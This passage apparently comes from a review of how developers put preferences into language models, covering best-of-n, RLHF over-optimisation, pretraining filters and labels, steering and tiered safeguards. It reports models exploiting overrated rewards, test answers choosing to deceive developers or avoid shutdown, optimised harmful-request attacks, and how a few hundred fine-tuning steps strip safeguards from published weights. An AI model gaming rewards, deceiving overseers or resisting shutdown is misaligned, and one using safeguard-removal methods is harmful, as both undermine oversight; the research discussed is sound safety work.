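Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a request for help making a fake credit card. The reference model gave instructions, and the tuned model strongly advised against it. With $m=10$, which exaggerates the effect of the tuning, the warning started to become incoherent. Running two models doubles the time and memory, so they suggest using the blend to find a good penalty and then retraining with it. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the blend.

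### Answers that are hard to find

An answer with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ draws to find on average. If only one answer in 10,000 solves a difficult problem, best-of-10 will find a solution about once in 1,000 attempts. Rejection sampling has the same difficulty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that using it to imitate the RLHF solution can take on the order of $e^{R/\lambda}$ draws, where $R$ is the range of the reward. When $R=1$, that is 55 draws at $\lambda=0.25$ but 485 million at $\lambda=0.05$.

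The ideal RLHF solution doesn't automatically make rare answers common either. If the solution to the difficult problem gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, ideal training at $\lambda=0.25$ raises its probability from 0.01 percent to about 0.5 percent, roughly the same as best-of-55. Raising it further requires a weaker penalty. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the ideal solution does too.

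In practice, training also has to find good answers, since it usually works by sampling answers from the model and scoring them. But training does this search once, while best-of-$n$ repeats it for every user. Training may also help the model apply what it learns on problems where good answers are common to problems where they are rare, which selecting among a fixed model's outputs can't do.

### Answers that the scorer overrates

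Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but a scorer gives it a perfect 1, and the scorer correctly gives every other answer 0.5. On answers drawn at random, the mean squared error is only 0.001, so the scorer looks excellent. Best-of-10 returns a worthless answer 1 percent of the time, but best-of-1,000 returns one 63 percent of the time, and ideal RLHF at $\lambda=0.05$ returns one 96 percent of the time.

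Huang and colleagues analyse this problem for methods that draw from a fixed model and score the draws. They measure the scorer's error $\varepsilon$ as the square root of its mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers. They also define the coverage coefficient of a better policy $\pi$ that the method is trying to match:

$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

This is the average squared weight in importance weighting, so $1/C$ is the effective sample size as a fraction of the number of draws. A high $C$ means that good answers are rare in the reference model's output, so the scorer can score them badly and still have a low average error. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method has cases where it falls short of the better policy by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$, however many answers it draws.

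For best-of-$n$, once $n$ is large enough compared with $C$, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

The first term falls because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second rises because more draws also include more answers that the scorer overrates. With the best choice of $n$, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms, so reducing it tenfold requires cutting the scorer's error by a factor of about 32. The best possible method would require a factor of only 10. Best-of-$n$ matches that rate if no good answer is much rarer in the reference model than in the better policy, but this condition is hard to meet.

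Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method, which multiplies each answer's probability by

$$\max\left(0,\frac{r(y)-c}{\beta}\right).$$

$\beta$ sets how cautious the method is, and $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, so a single high score counts for much less. With $\beta=0.05$, the worthless answer in the example above has a probability of only 1.1 percent. Equal values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ don't mean the same thing, so this doesn't show that the cautious method always gives better answers. But for a given $\beta$, extra draws can't push its results below a fixed guarantee, and it achieves the best possible rate if the developer chooses $\beta$ well.

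They tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy compared with a single draw:

| Scorer | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

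Changing the scorer mattered far more than changing the selection method. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for it but fixed $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-$n$. Across all their tasks, many of the differences were not statistically significant. They suspect this is because the answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-$n$ does well in that case.

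### How close training comes to the ideal

The proof of the RLHF solution allows $\pi$ to be any distribution. In practice, a developer can only adjust the parameters of one network, which must serve every prompt, and has a limited number of scored answers to train on. For this reason, Liu and colleagues describe standard methods as approximations to the ideal. These methods include direct preference optimisation, which trains on the human comparisons without a separate reward model.

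Mudgal and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-$n$ often achieved a higher reward than trained models at the same KL divergence. The ideal solution has the highest possible reward for its KL divergence, so a trained model that gets a lower reward than best-of-$n$ must have fallen short of it. The KL formula overstates best-of-$n$'s divergence, so correcting it would strengthen this conclusion. The evidence is still indirect because it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the network, the data or the training method.

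Training also suffers from over-optimisation. Liu and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained summarisation models to different distances from the reference model. With greater distance, people liked the summaries better at first, then less as the models overfitted the reward.

### Gans's case for and against RLHF

Gans treats RLHF as another way to put preferences into training. His contraction theorem doesn't apply to it, because RLHF is meant to raise the average quality of the outputs rather than keep it fixed. He proves separate results for a fixed objective, changing objectives and flawed scorers.

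If the objective is fixed and the reward equals an answer's true probability of being acceptable, an answer from the RLHF-trained model is more likely to exceed any given quality threshold than a single unselected draw from the reference model. Anyone who prefers acceptable answers therefore gains. Best-of-$n$ with the same scorer gives the same kind of improvement, so this theorem doesn't show that training is better than selection.

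Gans proves that when users have different objectives, a model trained hard on one objective will do worse on average than a system that picks the best answer for each user. That system can choose from every answer the reference model could give, at no cost and with a perfect scorer.

To see how much this benchmark matters, suppose only two answers to a prompt are any use, and the reference model gives each of them 1 percent of the time. The first user values them at 0.78 and 0.48, and the second at 0.42 and 0.72. Everything else is worth 0 to both. The scorer knows each user's values exactly:

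| Method | Draws | First user | Second user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for the first user, $\lambda$ near 0 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Reference model with selection | 20 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Reference model with selection | 300 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| RLHF for the first user, $\lambda=0.1$, with selection | 20 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Gans's benchmark | no limit | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

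Selecting from the reference model's answers beats the fully trained model only from about 110 draws. At 20 draws, milder training followed by selection does much better than either, because the training removes most useless answers but leaves the second user's favourite with a probability of nearly 5 percent. Gans also recommends a larger $\lambda$ when a developer has to train on an objective that may change.

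His last result is that RLHF amplifies errors in the reward. In his example, a reference model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer, which is also the rarest, has the highest reward. The reference model's answers are acceptable 74 percent of the time. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, RLHF concentrates on the worst answer and the rate falls to 40 percent.

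Selection with the same scorer fails in the same way. Best-of-4 raises the rate from 74 to 84 percent, but the rate is below 74 percent at 19 draws, is 47 percent at 100 and approaches 40 percent as $n$ grows. Ideal RLHF also helps at first, raising the rate to 86 percent at $\lambda=0.05$, but the rate falls to 55 percent at $\lambda=0.005$. A flawed scorer is therefore a reason to optimise less with either method. Selection has the advantage that a developer who discovers the flaw can replace the scorer or reduce $n$ without retraining the language model.

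Gans describes the choice between RLHF and best-of-n as whether to search for better answers during training or at each request. If RLHF takes as much compute as generating 30 million answers and works as well as best-of-4, it uses less compute overall after 10 million requests. RLHF can also be the only option when users won't wait for several drafts.

His general advice to apply preferences after training fits the scorer better than the language model, because a scorer that estimates whether a draft is acceptable is an ordinary two-class classifier. Suppose an acceptable answer is worth 1, an unacceptable one is worth −9, and writing a new draft is worth −0.5. The system should show a draft if its probability of being acceptable is at least 0.85. If the developer later decides that unacceptable answers are twice as bad, the threshold rises to 0.92.

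## What happens when preferences enter a language model at different stages?

A developer can apply a preference during pretraining (when a model first learns from text), during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), or to the outputs of a finished model. In experiments with small and medium-sized models, preferences applied during pretraining lasted longer than preferences added only in fine-tuning. The method mattered as much as the stage. Removing text worked well for keeping a model ignorant of particular facts, but sometimes made its behaviour worse. Preferences applied to outputs are the easiest to change, but they work only while the developer runs the model.

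### Labelling text from the start

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. Depending on the task, the models were to avoid offensive text, personal information or badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text. Korbak and colleagues then compared five ways of using the ratings with ordinary pretraining:

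- Filtering drops documents with low average scores and repeats the rest, which keeps the amount of training the same.
- Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" label before every sentence or line. The model learns from all the text, and the developer later starts each answer with the "good" label.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in badly rated passages.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log loss on each passage by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the passage's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the scores count.
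- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a predicted score from $R$.

Conditional training best balanced reducing unwanted text with preserving general ability. It cut the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model was slightly better than an ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. It did less well on programming problems, where ordinary pretraining did better than most of the methods. Filtering was also good at reducing unwanted text, but for personal information and code it reduced general ability more than any other method, measured by how far the model's text had moved from that of GPT-3, a much larger model.

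The two reweighting methods reduced unwanted text only slightly, and the models still lost a good deal of ability. With an ideal learner, weights of $e^{R/\beta}$ would have produced the same kind of distribution as ideal RLHF. Conditional training may have done better partly because it counts every passage equally and so doesn't reduce the effective sample size. Korbak and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

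They also tested adding the labels later, by taking ordinary models that had finished half or nine-tenths of their training and using labels only for the rest. On the personal-information task, the score for unwanted text was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. When another model searched for prompts that would draw out personal information, it needed ten rounds against the model trained with labels throughout to draw out as much as it did in one round against a fine-tuned model.

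The late-label models saw fewer labels and saw them later, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from timing. Korbak and colleagues also left RLHF out of the comparison because they couldn't get competitive results with it. A developer with a well-tuned RLHF system might see a smaller gap.

### Removing harmful text or rewriting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, worked with larger models, of 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained models on different selections of it. They then fine-tuned every model to refuse harmful requests, after which almost no harmful request succeeded with any of them. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and tried the harmful requests again:

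| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average score on nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful text it has never seen. Their rewritten versions of harmful text kept the facts and explained the danger. For example, a photograph caption about a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. An instruction-tuned model wrote much of the new material, so the pretrained models may also have picked up some of its tendency to refuse.

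They then added a warning marker at random positions in harmful passages, which taught the model to predict the marker near such text. A search method called SafeBeam uses these predictions when the model generates an answer. It extends several unfinished drafts with possible next tokens, then discards the half of the candidates most likely to be followed by the marker. This reduced the success rate of harmful requests to about 8 percent when the marker was used in pretraining, compared with about 30 percent when it was used only in fine-tuning.

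SafeBeam increases the computation needed to generate an answer. With four drafts and eight possible next tokens for each, the program has to check 32 candidates to add one token. It is also unclear whether the whole approach makes models refuse too often, because the paper's introduction reports a modest increase in unnecessary refusals, while its section on the test for them reports no increase.

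Harmful material can be introduced after pretraining has begun. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) started with safe text and added the rewritten text, refusals and markers from the beginning, after 20 or 60 percent of training, or never. With ordinary sampling, the pretrained models were safest when the additions began at 20 or 60 percent, and least safe when there were none. With SafeBeam, starting the additions at the beginning worked best, since it gives the model the longest time to learn what the marker means.

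Starting early didn't reduce general ability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2 percent with the additions from the beginning and 36.1 percent without them. Most of that difference came from trivia questions, where the scores were 12.7 and 6.0 percent. Maini and colleagues found almost no difference on the same trivia test between raw and safe-only text, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

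### Filtering facts and filtering behaviour

Filtering worked much better when the aim was to keep a model from learning specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to biological threats. A program searched each document for suspicious terms. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of them, about 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a trained classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

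The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the filtered subjects when O'Brien and colleagues scored each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when the prompt listed all the options together, perhaps because the wording may have contained clues to the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on general tests, including tests of physical common sense and most school and university subjects.

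One proposed explanation is that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, such as rudeness or a readiness to help with harmful requests. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model can't easily work it out from the rest, whereas a model can be rude without knowing any particular fact. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it remains a hypothesis because the studies also used different filters, model sizes and tests.

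Gu and colleagues found that a fact must appear in the training data with some minimum frequency before a model learns it. This is another reason why filtering can work, since a filter can miss some documents and still keep a fact below that frequency. But the minimum falls as models grow, so an imperfect filter might fail in larger ones.

The evidence so far suggests that filtering training data becomes more effective as the training budget grows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found this both for removing whole documents and for removing only the relevant tokens. With documents removed, the largest models needed about 30 times as much compute as unfiltered models to reach the same loss on the unwanted subject. With tokens removed, they needed more than 7,000 times as much. Removing tokens also did less damage to other subjects for the same effect on the unwanted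 one. However, these figures measure average loss on a subject, and a large model could still learn a few important facts.

Filtering may hurt model performance more when developers run short of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested filters meant to raise the quality of web text when compute was plentiful and data was scarce. With enough compute, models trained on unfiltered text performed best. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this setting, since their filtered models went through the data only slightly more than once. A developer who already trains on all the available text repeatedly would lose more by deleting 8 percent of it.

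### Keeping toxic text in

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out the most toxic 9 percent of The Pile reduced the model's toxic output by about 18 percent on average, but also made the model about 1 percent worse at recognising toxic text. The loss in recognition is small, but it may make the model harder to steer away from writing toxic text later.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took this idea further by deliberately adding toxic text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on some 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up 0 to 25 percent of the total. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so models with more 4chan text also trained for longer.

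One explanation is that a network has fewer independent directions in its internal signals than concepts to represent, so many concepts have to share them. If toxic text is rare in training, toxicity may share a direction with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it then damages those as well. In a toy network that learned twelve patterns with four dimensions, giving an under-represented pattern more training data made its direction more distinct from the others.

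The language models behaved consistently with this. Simple classifiers detected toxicity better from the internal signals of the model trained on data with 25 percent 4chan text than from those of the clean model. Without correction, more 4chan text generally made a model's output more toxic. But with steering, which shifts the signals away from the toxic direction as the model writes, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10 percent, then increased at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level.

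The best share could be very different for a larger model, or for a preference other than avoiding toxicity. The experiment also doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues. Recognising insults helps a model avoid them, but teaching a model how to make a pathogen doesn't help when the goal is for it not to know.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

Developers can also add text that describes the behaviour they want. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this on the behaviour of AI systems themselves. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that contained different amounts of discussion about AI. The models then answered questions in which an AI assistant chooses between following its developers' intentions and, for example, deceiving them or avoiding being switched off. The table gives the share of answers that went against the developers'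 intentions:

| Pretraining text | Questions drawn from articles | Questions drawn from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding a small amount of text about good behaviour helped more than removing the discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues had generated around 2,800 documents for each article question, describing similar situations, so the improvement on those questions could come from training on material that resembled the test. But the improvement was just as large on the textbook questions, for which they wrote no documents. The experiments didn't measure whether a model behaves well over a long task, which is harder than choosing the right answer to a question.

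The difference persisted after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same conversations and preference comparisons, then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model with ordinary pretraining still chose badly on 34 percent of the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The fine-tuning data mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests rather than deception or avoiding shutdown, so fine-tuning on those behaviours might have closed more of the gap.

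After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one with ordinary pretraining. Li and colleagues found a similar result with 4chan text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in fine-tuning.

The main obstacle to changing pretraining is the computing time it requires, since each of these models took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor. Fine-tuning used only about 4 billion tokens of conversations, compared with 550 billion tokens for pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the new text only in the last tenth of pretraining, which lets a developer start from an existing model. The additions lowered the average score on seven general tests by at most 4 percentage points.

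That result is more encouraging for late changes than the experiments of Korbak and colleagues, where using labels only in the last tenth of training worked much worse than using them throughout. The difference may arise because new documents describe the wanted behaviour directly, while with labels the model has to infer what separates good passages from bad ones.

### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things the developer didn't mean to change. Researchers call this the alignment tax. Li and colleagues measured it as the rise in log loss on ordinary web text, alongside toxicity on two sets of prompts. An outside classifier, Perspective API, rated the toxicity from 0 to 100. The first number in each cell is for ToxiGen, which has prompts about minority groups, and the second is for Real Toxicity Prompts, which has unfinished sentences likely to lead to toxic text:

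| Correction | Toxicity, clean pretraining | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 | 2.62 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 / 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 | 2.65 |
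| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 | 3.23 |

For the clean model, preference optimisation raised the loss on web text by 0.11, which increased perplexity by about 12 percent. Some of this increase may reflect a change in style rather than lost ability, because a model trained to write like an assistant will predict web pages less well even if it retains all its knowledge. Tests of knowledge and reasoning would separate the two better.

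Developers can limit the tax by mixing some pretraining text into fine-tuning, so that forgetting it raises the training loss. They then have to choose the share of that text, and too large a share will weaken the preference. They can also average the model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning. This resembles the blending of two models' token scores described earlier, but it produces a single model, so generating an answer takes no extra computation. Developers can try several averages without training again.

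Calibration can also suffer, even if training reaches the ideal RLHF solution. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to answer A and 0.3 to answer B, and these are the true chances that each is right. If the reward for an answer equals its chance of being right, ideal training with $\lambda=0.25$ multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.4/0.25}$, or about 5, which raises its probability to 0.92. The model will be right more often because it picks A more often, but a user who reads 0.92 as the chance that A is right will trust it too much, since that chance is still 0.7.

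The developer can partly undo this by dividing all the log odds by a number fitted on held-out questions. Dividing by 2.9 brings the 0.92 back to 0.70. For a question where the true chance is 0.9, training raises the model's probability to more than 0.99, and the same division lowers it to 0.87. The correction isn't exact because training changes the log odds more on some questions than on others. It works only on short answers whose probabilities the program can compare, not on written statements of the model's confidence.

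Answers become less varied for the same reason. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the exponential of the entropy, which gives the equivalent number of equally likely answers, was 2.8 before training. Ideal training lowers it to 2.4 at $\lambda=0.25$, and at $\lambda=0.05$ the model almost always gives the same answer. A developer who then uses best-of-$n$ will get many nearly identical drafts.

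Preferences applied in pretraining can make a model's text less varied too. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training, and to some extent filtering, reduced variety, while models trained with the reweighting methods kept their variety but repeated words slightly more often. None of the methods caused a collapse in variety, so a developer may lose only a little variety while getting much less unwanted text.

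### Fine-tuning compared with steering

The table from Li and colleagues also compares fine-tuning, which changes the model, with steering, which corrects it as it writes. With clean pretraining, weak steering gave less toxic text than either kind of fine-tuning and raised the loss less. Steering also needs very little computation because it adds a fixed shift to the signals of 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, the units that combine information from different parts of the text.

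When pretraining included 4chan text, weak steering did better than preference optimisation on ToxiGen but worse on Real Toxicity Prompts. Li and colleagues say that weak steering beat all the baselines, but in that comparison only the steered model had the benefit of toxic pretraining. They also aimed the steering directly at toxicity, while their fine-tuning data taught general helpfulness and was not chosen to reduce toxicity. Fine-tuning on examples of toxic and polite replies would be a fairer comparison.

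Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and this harm grows quickly with the strength of the steering. Strongly steering the model trained with 4chan text almost eliminated toxic replies on ToxiGen, but raised its perplexity on web text by about 84 percent. Li and colleagues also optimised the wording of 200 harmful requests against each model. Under strong steering, 38.5 percent of these attacks still succeeded against the model trained with 4chan text, compared with 46 percent against the model trained without it. With 200 requests, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

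Unlike steering, best-of-$n$ has to generate several drafts for each response, so the earlier evidence that it achieves high reward at a given KL divergence doesn't show whether it beats fine-tuning with the same amount of compute. The reward model that picks the drafts usually also scores the results, so the comparison should also include ratings from people or an independent scorer.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

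Companies already apply different preferences to the same trained model. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that prevent some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic offers Mythos only through trusted access programs, with safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

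Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the safeguards in the previous version, Fable 5, which were a form of post-hoc adjustment. The system automatically passed certain risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could not complete them.

A weaker answer hurts an innocent user less than a refusal does, which also lowers the best threshold. Suppose the loss is 990 for answering a harmful request, 10 for wrongly refusing a harmless one, and 1 for wrongly passing it to the weaker model. If refusal is the only alternative to answering, the developer should refuse any request that is at least 1 percent likely to be harmful. If the developer can instead pass requests to a weaker model that can't do the harm, the threshold falls to about 0.1 percent. The developer can therefore be more cautious for the same loss to innocent users.

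These safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights (the trained parameters), anyone can run the model without the program that checks requests. Changes made in training remain in the published weights, but safeguards added by fine-tuning are weak. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most several hundred steps of further fine-tuning consistently undid existing safeguards of this kind. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest, trains a model to scramble its internal signals on dangerous subjects. In their tests, it quickly lost its effect when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text.

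Their filtered models were much more resistant to fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, and the models were still resistant after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. An attack of that size took only 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be harder. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000.

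Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using facts it never learned if someone puts them in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a research abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

For a company that keeps its weights private, the same weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users. Other users would get a model that had never learned the material, so tricking it into ignoring its safeguards would reveal much less. In the experiments, a model could find an answer in a short abstract, but a scientist would need it to combine and reason about many documents, which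 may be much harder without background knowledge. *Position* (2026) notes that retraining a model from scratch is feasible only for developers with a lot of compute and expertise. A provider that filtered too much could add documents to the database immediately, but would have to retrain the model to give it the missing background.
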